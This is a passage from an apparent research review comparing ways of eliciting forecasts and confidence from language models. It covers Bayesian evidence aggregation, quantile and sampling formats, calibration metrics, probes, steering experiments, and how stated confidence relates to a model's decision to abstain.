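*LEAP* builds a forecast from the model's estimates on separate pieces of evidence instead of asking the model for the forecast directly. A search gathers evidence, such as news articles and official reports. The model reads each item in a separate call and estimates what that item alone implies about the answer. For a number, this estimate consists of a value μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, which a program sets according to how strong the model judges the evidence to be. The starting distribution, or prior, comes from historical data if there are any and otherwise from one more model call without evidence. The program combines the prior and the estimates with Bayes' rule, and the user reads the quantiles off the resulting distribution.

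With normal distributions and equal weights, the formulas are simple. If the prior has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the combined forecast has

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² (μ₀/σ₀² + Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²).

Suppose past years suggest 900 measles cases with a standard deviation of 400. One report suggests 1,300 (standard deviation 300), and a weaker one suggests 1,100 (standard deviation 600). Combining these gives a forecast of 1,148 cases with a standard deviation of 223 and an 80% interval from 862 to 1,434. A user can remove one report and see exactly how the forecast changes.

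The formula for σ doesn't contain the values μᵢ, so the interval in the example would be just as narrow if the second report pointed to 300 cases instead of 1,100. This is a weakness, because disagreement between sources ought to make a forecaster less certain. *LEAP* also drops any item whose value is more than four standard deviations from a prior based on historical data, since such values often come from mistakes with units. In the example, that would remove every report of more than 2,500 cases, including an accurate early warning of an exceptional outbreak.

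*LEAP* compares this procedure with a single call in which the same model reads all the evidence and writes a forecast. On numerical questions, the procedure had lower error, measured by a version of the CRPS, for all five models tested. The error fell least for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.259 to 0.258) and most for GPT-5.4-mini (0.541 to 0.020). Some of this gain comes from the prior, which the single call didn't receive. In a further test on one model, giving the single call the same prior raised its overall score, where higher is better, from 0.651 to 0.674. The procedure scored 0.728 with the prior and 0.643 without it. Eliciting judgments about evidence therefore seems to help only when combined with a good prior. The further test pools numerical and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how much of the numerical gain would remain if the single call also had the prior.

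### A direct comparison of formats

No published study appears to have had the same models answer the same forecasting questions as quantiles, fixed bins and samples, and scored the answers against the outcomes. The experiments above compare at most two formats, or several that produce the same family of distributions. We can't compare formats across studies either, because the questions differ too much. For example, GPT-5.1's 90% intervals contained 75% of the true values on news questions, while its 80% intervals contained 65% of the results of economics experiments.

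Some of the necessary data may already exist. The simulated game that Merrill and colleagues used comes with paired questions, one about quantiles of a civilization's future treasury and one about the probability that the treasury will exceed its earlier level. The quantiles also imply a probability for the second question, so researchers could compare the implied and stated probabilities without new model calls.

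Such a test could include samples without needing many draws. With n independent draws, the share below any value x varies around the true F(x) with variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/n, which adds ∫F(1 − F)dx / n to the expected CRPS. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected CRPS without this error is ∫F(1 − F)dx, so 30 draws raise it by about 3% and 100 draws by 1%. If a model's samples scored 20% worse than its quantiles over many questions, the small number of draws could explain only a small part of the gap.

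## Probabilities for single events and single answers

A question with two possible outcomes needs only one probability, so it is the easiest case for comparing formats. It is also the most studied. Most experiments use quiz or exam questions and elicit the probability that the model's own answer is right. The model can state this probability as a percentage. A program can read the token probability of the answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "True", a measure known as P(True). The user can also ask the question several times and take the share of answers that agree.

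Agreement across calls and the answer's token probability measure how readily the model produces an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. A model that has learned a popular misconception can give the same wrong answer in every call. A stated percentage is meant to be the chance that the answer is right, but the model may have no good way to work it out.

### Calibration and ranking

Most of these experiments measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. For N answers, of which n_b fall into bin b,

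ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

A second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), evaluates ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. In one format it states 70% for every answer, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. In another it states 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one, so its ECE is 0.29 and its AUROC is 1. The Brier scores are almost the same, 0.21 and 0.22. But a user who learns from past questions that 95% goes with right answers and 85% with wrong ones can use the second format to tell them apart. No correction can make this possible in the first format, because every answer gets the same probability.

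A decomposition from weather forecasting shows both qualities inside the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and is the same for every format used to score the same answers. In the example, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the first format and 0.2185 − 0.21 + 0.21 for the second.

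Real models can come close to the first format. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reasoned through grade-school math problems and stated its confidence in each answer. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% every time. The ECE was only 0.064, but the stated confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong.

### Two early comparisons

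Two studies from 2023 compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, and their results seem to conflict. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences usually state confidence that is better calibrated than their "conditional probabilities". Many providers didn't return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated these as the share of the most common answer among ten samples per question. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among several answers performed better than stated confidence.

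Tian and colleagues' results also depend on the measure. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement, with an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.078. But agreement was slightly ahead, with 0.950 against 0.937, when they averaged the accuracy of the model's most confident answers over all possible cutoffs.

The prompt also affected calibration. On science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.256 for agreement and 0.234 for stated confidence in a single guess, but it fell to 0.065 when the model gave four guesses with a probability for each. Xiong and colleagues included a prompt of this kind, and the table shows their averages for GPT-3.5 over five datasets.

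| Format | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence in one answer, after reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated confidence in several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.187 | 0.730 |

With several guesses, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as agreement, but agreement still ranked the answers better. So the two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

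The advantage of agreement varied greatly between subjects. It raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on the math problems, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law. This is probably because a faulty calculation can end in many different numbers, while a multiple-choice law question has only a few wrong options, so wrong answers can more easily agree. Agreement had no advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, where GPT-4's stated confidence beat it on both of Tian and colleagues' measures.

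### The same answer after different prompts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much such comparisons depend on the measurement procedure. They asked five open-weight models questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations. In one reply, each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts.

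The score for an answer with several tokens was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If "Isaac Newton" has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, whereas the product would be 0.36. The geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability |
| --- | --- |
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.57 |
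| The question alone, with "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.55 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short answer | 0.72 |
| The original request for a guess and its probability | 0.76 |

The AUROC of the stated probabilities was 0.70 in every condition, so a researcher could conclude that either format ranks answers better, depending on the condition. Most of the difference came from asking for a short answer. An assistant given only the question probably tends to begin a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer unlikely even if the model could answer correctly.

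The calibration results shifted just as much. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original request. The first figure is closer to the accuracy of a model that gets 30% of the questions right, and the second to that of a model that gets 70% right. Moving from the first prompt to the last changed the ECE gap between stated and token probabilities by 0.29 on average, about the size of the gap itself (0.30). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better-calibrated format changed.

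These results can explain conflicts between studies that read token probabilities, but they explain the 2023 disagreement only indirectly, since both of those studies sampled answers. A model draws its samples from token probabilities that depend on the prompt, so changing the prompt could also change agreement among the samples, but Kim and Kang didn't test that. Their models were also fairly small (most had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion) and answered without reasoning first. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the better-ranking format never changed.

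Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the reply and let the model write only the probability. A correct answer in its standard spelling got 11 points more confidence than the same answer under another accepted name. Correct answers got 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, about half that difference.

A user's next message can also change how the formats compare. *Not One Belief* (2026) scored several formats before and after a user tried to persuade the model. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, that of the answer's token probability rose from 0.23 to 0.41, and that of P(True) stayed near 0.2. Stated confidence was still not well calibrated after the persuasion attempt, because it and accuracy had both fallen and it remained about 0.3 below accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*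 (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators state which signal they tested, and notes that users mostly rely on what the model writes.

### Twice the resolution at ten times the cost

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares stated confidence with agreement using the decomposition above. It tests five Qwen2.5 models on six sets of factual questions and math problems, for a total of 30 combinations. It measures agreement across ten answers to each question, and stated confidence using the five verbal labels mentioned earlier, each with a fixed probability. Both measures are available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of these right.

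Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.033 against 0.068. Agreement had about twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Someone who gave every answer a 28% chance of being right would score 0.202. Stated confidence improved on this by 0.031 and agreement by 0.056. Agreement's poorer calibration added only about 0.006 to its Brier score.

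Stated confidence had a low ECE but was rarely informative. After recalibration on separate questions, it never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions. It behaved much like a forecast that always gives the historical average, which can have a low ECE without distinguishing one case from another.

These questions also ranged from easy to very hard, so a score that tracked only the difficulty of each combination would have some resolution, even if it didn't separate right from wrong answers within one. If both formats gained equally from this, agreement's advantage within a combination is larger than a factor of two. But all the models belong to one older family and have at most 7 billion parameters, and 20 of the 30 combinations contributed nothing to this comparison.

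Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions, so a user may not need ten.

### Four formats in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, added hedging phrases such as "I think" to the comparison. They gave 23 open-weight models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The token probability of the option letter was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, hedging phrases and, last, stated percentages. For some models, the stated confidence in the chosen answer was below 25%, the chance that a random guess among four options is correct.

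Terranova and colleagues turned each phrase into numbers by asking native speakers what range of confidence it conveyed and fitting a distribution to their replies. Their version of the ECE spreads each answer over the bins according to this distribution, which puts hedging at a disadvantage. Suppose a model says "probably" every time, people take this to mean 50% to 90%, and 70% of the answers are right. The model's ECE would be above 0, whereas it would be 0 if the model had stated 70% each time. Hedging phrases still do better than stated percentages, and the gap between hedging and agreement may be smaller than it appears.

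The ranking changed when the models wrote answers without seeing options, with an ECE of 0.490 for hedging phrases and 0.537 for the average token probability. An option letter stands for the whole answer, whereas the token probabilities of a written answer also reflect how natural the wording is. The prompt also affected the letter probabilities, whose ECE was 0.11 after a plain question and 0.28 when the prompt also showed examples of hedged answers and asked for one.

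The effect of post-training on calibration depended on the response format. Post-training improved the calibration of percentages and hedging phrases, but it made token probabilities and agreement worse calibrated, though better at ranking answers.

Most of these comparisons use English or other widely spoken languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages. The ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. The prompts led to the same choice on only 73% of the African-language questions, but stated confidence was also less well calibrated on that 73%.

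### Training a model to state better percentages

Developers can reward a model for good calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier score, so honest confidence earns the most. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. Between an easier and a harder set of math problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

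Wang and colleagues attribute this to the confidence models state before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%. This kind of training gives feedback on the values the model happens to write, and the push toward or away from a value is proportional to the probability of writing it. A model that almost never writes 30% therefore gets almost no feedback on that value, even when it would be the right answer.

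Their remedy is to train the model first on examples with a wide range of percentages. The model writes 50 answers to each question, and the target for each answer is the average of z (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and the share of the 50 that are right. If 30 are right, a right answer gets (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% and a wrong one gets (0 + 0.6)/2 = 30%. The average target is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the success rate. Across 16 benchmarks, starting with this stage improved calibration and ranking with all five training methods they tried. The model in effect learns from repeated sampling during training, so users can get some of the benefit of repeated sampling from a single reply.

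### Five estimates instead of one

Another way to avoid a few favorite percentages is the multi-estimate format described earlier, with five estimates of one probability and a weight for each. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* gives an example. The model reads about Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is

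0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%.

The model answered 2% when asked directly, which matches the weighted average of the possible probabilities it gave. A consistent forecaster's answers should always match in this way, apart from rounding, because that average is its probability of the event. When the two differ by more than noise, the format has changed the answer.

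The study ran 45 preregistered tests on five model set-ups to look for such changes and for several known biases. Eleven tests confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum the study had set as meaningful. In that test, the prompt gave the outcome and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B's error was 10.7 points larger with five estimates than with one. Averaging may be part of the reason, since an average reaches 100% only if every estimate with any weight does. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4.2 points in the same test.

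The five-estimate format also changed the influence of irrelevant numbers, in a direction that depended on the model. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means that the estimate moves in full proportion to the irrelevant number, the format lowered this influence from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for GPT-OSS-120B.

A later experiment tested four models on two kinds of problem with exact answers. The first required Bayes' rule. The second required a weighted average over two groups. For example, if 60% of people belong to a group with a 50% success rate and the rest to a group with a 40% success rate, the overall success rate is 46%. Half of the prompts for the second kind gave failure rates instead of success rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

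| Request | Bayes' rule | Average over groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One percentage | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One percentage after a written calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for five estimates instead of one helped on one kind of problem and hurt on the other, and a written calculation was better than either. Asking the model to weight its estimates raised its error on Bayes' rule problems by 2.75 points. Using those weights in the average, rather than ignoring them, changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the request must have changed the estimates themselves.

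### Responding to new information

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether the multi-estimate format affects how much a model changes its probability when given new information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. In separate calls, the models gave the probability of a statement before any new information, after information that supported it, and after information that weakened it. Movement in the table is the average shift in the right direction. Extreme answers are probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95%.

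| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 set-ups that Jhang tested. This helps because a model that starts at 100% can't move up when it gets supporting evidence. The effect on movement ranged from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.5.

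The format also made Qwen3-8B's response to evidence less reliable, since the share of supporting news that lowered the probability rose from 14% to 34%. Averaging that only pulled answers toward the middle would have shrunk the shifts without reversing them. Using only the estimate with the highest weight cut the shrinkage in Qwen3-8B's shifts from 7.9 to 4.6 points but didn't reduce OLMo-2's. The test items have no correct probabilities, so a smaller shift isn't necessarily worse, but a shift in the wrong direction is.

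Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, studied updating over several candidate answers. They gave each candidate i an evidence weight b(i) and fitted the formula

log q′(i) = α(log q(i) + log b(i)) + c,

where q and q′ are the model's probabilities before and after the evidence. Bayes' rule corresponds to α = 1 if b is the true likelihood. The formula explained about 76% of the variation, and α depended on the prompt. Token probabilities showed a similar pattern to stated ones where both were available. But Farmer and colleagues constructed the weights themselves, so the value of α doesn't show whether the models moved by the right amount.

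### Averaging over every percentage

A program can get a similar average without asking for five estimates by weighting each percentage the model might write by its probability, as *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* does. This could improve ranking by breaking ties between events that get the same written reply. In the earlier example, the most likely reply was "10%" but the average was 18%. For a second event, the model might write "10%" with probability 0.95 and "30%" with probability 0.05. Its average would be 11%, so it would rank below the first event.

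The method's forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The system also searched for news, identified trends and recalibrated its forecasts using other events, so we can't tell how much the averaging contributed. With 72 events, some of the gap could also be luck. The paper doesn't report a ranking measure.

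If a model reasons before it answers, a user would instead have to average the percentages from several calls, which brings back the extra compute of repeated sampling.

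## Measurements inside the model and of its later behavior

When two formats give different distributions for next year's measles cases, a measurement that doesn't depend on either format could help decide between them. Researchers have looked for one in the numbers the network computes before it answers, which they can read if the model is open-weight. They have also looked at what the model does afterwards, such as whether it stands by an answer or withdraws it, which they can observe in any model.

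A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations for every token. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to estimate some quantity from these activations without changing the language model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results.

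### Reading a distribution before the first digit

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* tests whether a probe can recover the distribution of a model's numerical answers before the model writes any of them. The researchers generated series of 3 to 40 numbers from sine waves, other simple curves and random noise, and had Llama-2-7B predict the next number in each series 100 times at a temperature of 1. Llama-2 writes numbers digit by digit, so when it has written only the "4" of 4,200, the text doesn't yet show whether the number will be in the tens or the thousands.

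The probe reads the activations of the last eight layers at the end of the series, 32,768 numbers in all. One part of the probe predicts the power of ten, and another predicts the value on that scale (3 and 4.2 for 4,200). The probe learns quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss described earlier, with the model's own samples in place of true values. Suppose the samples for one series are 80, 90, 100, 120 and 200, and the probe has to estimate their 75% quantile. An estimate of 120 has a loss of 0.25 × (40 + 30 + 20) for the samples below it and 0.75 × 80 for the one above, or 82.5 in total. An estimate of 100 has a loss of 97.5, and one of 200 has a loss of 102.5. The loss is lowest at 120, the smallest sample with at least three quarters of the samples at or below it.

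The probe worked well on new series of the same kind. For values between −1 and 1, its mean squared error in predicting the average of the model's samples was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series. Its 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the samples, depending on the scale of the data, and its 90% intervals contained about 91%. As a forecast of the true next value, the probe's estimate was about as good as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The probe worked less well on different data. When it was trained on the artificial series and applied to real ones, such as numbers of births and airline passengers, its 90% intervals contained only 67.7% of the samples.

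A probe can largely predict the spread of the samples beforehand, so the spread isn't an accident of writing digits one at a time. But these results can't show that the spread is the model's uncertainty, because the probe learned to predict the samples, including any distortions in them. If the researchers had sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a probe on the same activations would have learned narrower intervals and could have passed the same coverage test. The sampler in this study already trimmed the distribution by dropping the least likely tokens at each step, which held up to 5% of the probability.

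Training a second probe to predict the model's stated quantiles wouldn't settle which distribution to choose either. If both probes succeeded, we would know only that the activations contain enough information to produce both.

A probe can also succeed by picking up simple features of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, probes predicted from a question alone whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning more than usual. For factual questions, most probes became informative within the first 5% of the network's depth. But a predictor that only counted the question's words, giving rare words more weight, did at least as well as the probe at that depth in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set. Probes on deeper layers beat the word counts in all 11, but the study had excluded combinations in which no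 layer did. In the number experiment, a noisy series probably leads to widely spread samples, so that probe may likewise be partly detecting noise in the input.

### Coherence of probabilities from probes

Other probes assign probabilities to statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses probes trained on labeled examples to classify statements as true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things. It applies them to 12 open-weight models and treats the probability a probe assigns to "true" as a measure of how strongly the model believes a statement P, such as "Oslo is in Norway". It uses another probe for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P".

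In the logic the study uses, such a conditional can be true only if P is true, so it can't be more probable than P. Three similar inequalities connect the other probabilities. As mentioned earlier, at most 0.2% of statement pairs satisfied all four, but most of the violations were small. Making a pair's nine probabilities coherent typically required changing each one by about 1.5 percentage points for city locations, 5.2 for medical facts and 6.2 for word definitions.

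The near-zero rate of exact coherence is weak evidence that a model's beliefs are inconsistent. If one probe gives "Oslo is in Norway" 0.90 and the other gives "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway" 0.91, the pair fails, but an error of 0.01 in either probe could be the cause. The first inequality is also stricter than the usual rules of probability, under which learning x can make P more likely. Finally, the probes learned from statements labeled true or false. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that these labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's own belief.

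The study's main measure, belief stability, is how well a belief P holds up alongside other statements. It is the share of statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold for belief. To test whether stability affects behavior, the researchers paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model's judgment of each one three times. The model's support for its first judgment changed more for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in just 11 combinations. If the effect is real, a belief's probability alone doesn't show how easily a conversation can change it.

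### How a model produces a stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or evaluates its answer while producing it and retrieves the result later. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt gave a question and the model's answer, then a line break and a request to rate the confidence in that answer. It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. At each position, the network can use only the text up to that point, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

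The researchers computed the average difference between activations for high and low ratings, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at one position, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers suggests that the network stores an evaluation at the line break and later passes it to the colon.

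Further interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages, the rating fell to the lowest category, and restoring only the line break's original activations brought back part of the confidence. They also inserted the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell even though the question's text hadn't changed, and the opposite swap raised a low rating. Swaps between two questions with high ratings didn't have this effect, so the line break's activations carry information about both confidence and the answer's content.

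Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the connections that carry information from one token position to another. Blocking those from the question and answer to the colon changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control block did. With a short prompt, blocking those from the line break to the colon changed the rating in about 21% of cases. With the original long prompt, the line-break block had no effect, perhaps because the information also traveled through the tokens in between. They consider retrieval of a stored evaluation the main route in these experiments, but not necessarily the only one.

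The stored evaluation contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position that produces the answer's first token didn't change the stated confidence.

This helps to locate some format effects. When the same question and answer precede a request for a percentage in one prompt and a request for a verbal label in another, the activations at the line break are identical. Any disagreement between the two replies must arise later, when the model processes the request and turns its stored evaluation into a number or a word. The stored evaluation may itself be wrong. No published study appears to have traced a stated distribution in this way. When a model gives quantiles for measles cases, there may be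 no earlier answer for it to evaluate.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% and 85% of the variation on new questions, respectively. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains information about its accuracy that it doesn't use when stating its confidence.

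The perpendicular weights are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because probes with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions. For example, if one probe uses only activation A and the other only activation B, their weights are perpendicular, but if A and B have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, their predictions do too. Also, the accuracy probe learned from graded answers, which the model doesn't have when it states its confidence.

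Their comparison of two prompts is more relevant to the response format. They computed one direction from the difference between high and low stated confidence and another from the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the similarity between these directions reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Asking for the solution and the rating together therefore changed both the reply and the activations behind the rating.

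### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's confidence should also affect what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option for abstaining. Stated confidence and token probabilities, both measured beforehand, each helped predict when a model would abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, steering from low to high confidence reduced abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. But the researchers had derived the steering direction from the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so steering may have partly affected the choice to abstain directly, rather than through the model's confidence in its answer.

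Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the confidence rating from the later decision more cleanly. The model answered a question and then rated its confidence, in a prompt that didn't mention a later decision. In a new prompt, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran used the AUROC to measure how well each measure of confidence predicted this decision and how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

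Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, some of which used models that reason before answering. For token probabilities, the average difference was not distinguishable from zero.

A difference like this can arise even when stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 60% confidence for half its answers and 80% for the other half, is right at exactly those rates, and shows users only the 80% answers. Its stated confidence predicts the decision to show an answer with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

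Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. In four models that answered without reasoning, on two question sets each, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. Kumaran argues that the remainder must therefore reflect a separate readiness to commit to an answer, because if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

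This argument assumes that the noise disappears between the rating and the decision. If a model overrates an answer and the error persists, it will state high confidence and then show the answer to the user. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern in the data. The experiment therefore shows that part of the stated confidence guides behavior without tracking the truth. That part could be a readiness to commit or a lasting mistake about how likely the answer is to be right.

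The activations don't settle the same question either. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe at the position just after the answer, before any mention of the decision, predicted whether the model would withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the decision depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. In the invented example, a probe that recovered the model's confidence exactly would have an AUROC of 1 for the decision and 0.62 for correctness. More surprisingly, the decision probe's outputs fell into two clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld, so something close to a yes/no decision seems to exist before the model is prompted for one.

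To test whether stated confidence and token probabilities each affect the decision to withhold an answer, Kumaran computed a steering direction from each and removed the part the two directions shared. Steering Gemma 4 toward low stated confidence made it withhold more answers. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld few answers. Steering along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed these decisions, so both signals appear to influence them. Kumaran didn't attempt this separation in Gemma 3, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the most relevant layer.

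Kumaran concludes that token probabilities mainly reflect the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by it. In models that don't reason first, there is good evidence for the claim about token probabilities. After the part that stated confidence could predict was removed, these models' token probabilities still separated right from wrong answers with a median AUROC of 0.69. In reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, probably because much of the uncertainty is in the reasoning and little is left at the final token. The two formats can therefore disagree about an answer without either being a faulty measurement of the other.

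### One number behind sixteen prompts

Decisions can also reveal information that a stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, models gave the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate call, chose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability summarized everything the model could infer about the patient, adding the action wouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, though only slightly for the strongest models. The researchers interpret this as models knowing more than they say, but noise could also explain it. If a model's underlying estimate is 60% but its replies vary between 50% and 70%, an action from another call provides a second reading of that estimate, which adds information even if the model withheld nothing.

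In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for such noise and compare many more formats. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Models answered 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice of range. Others asked for a decision, sometimes with a stated probability threshold, penalties for each kind of error or betting odds.

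Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 replies to a case. For a yes/no decision,

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Each prompt has its own α and β, so the same z can lead to different behavior under different prompts. With α = −1.4 and β = 2, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 67%. If the prompt's instruction had been to say yes above 50%, the model would be applying the wrong threshold, but its replies would still depend on the same hidden number as its replies to the other prompts.

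Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number z from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. They then used the threshold in the instructions to fix each conversion and predicted decisions under a kind of instruction they hadn't used for fitting. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. In weaker models, different formats can sometimes express the same estimate on mismatched scales.

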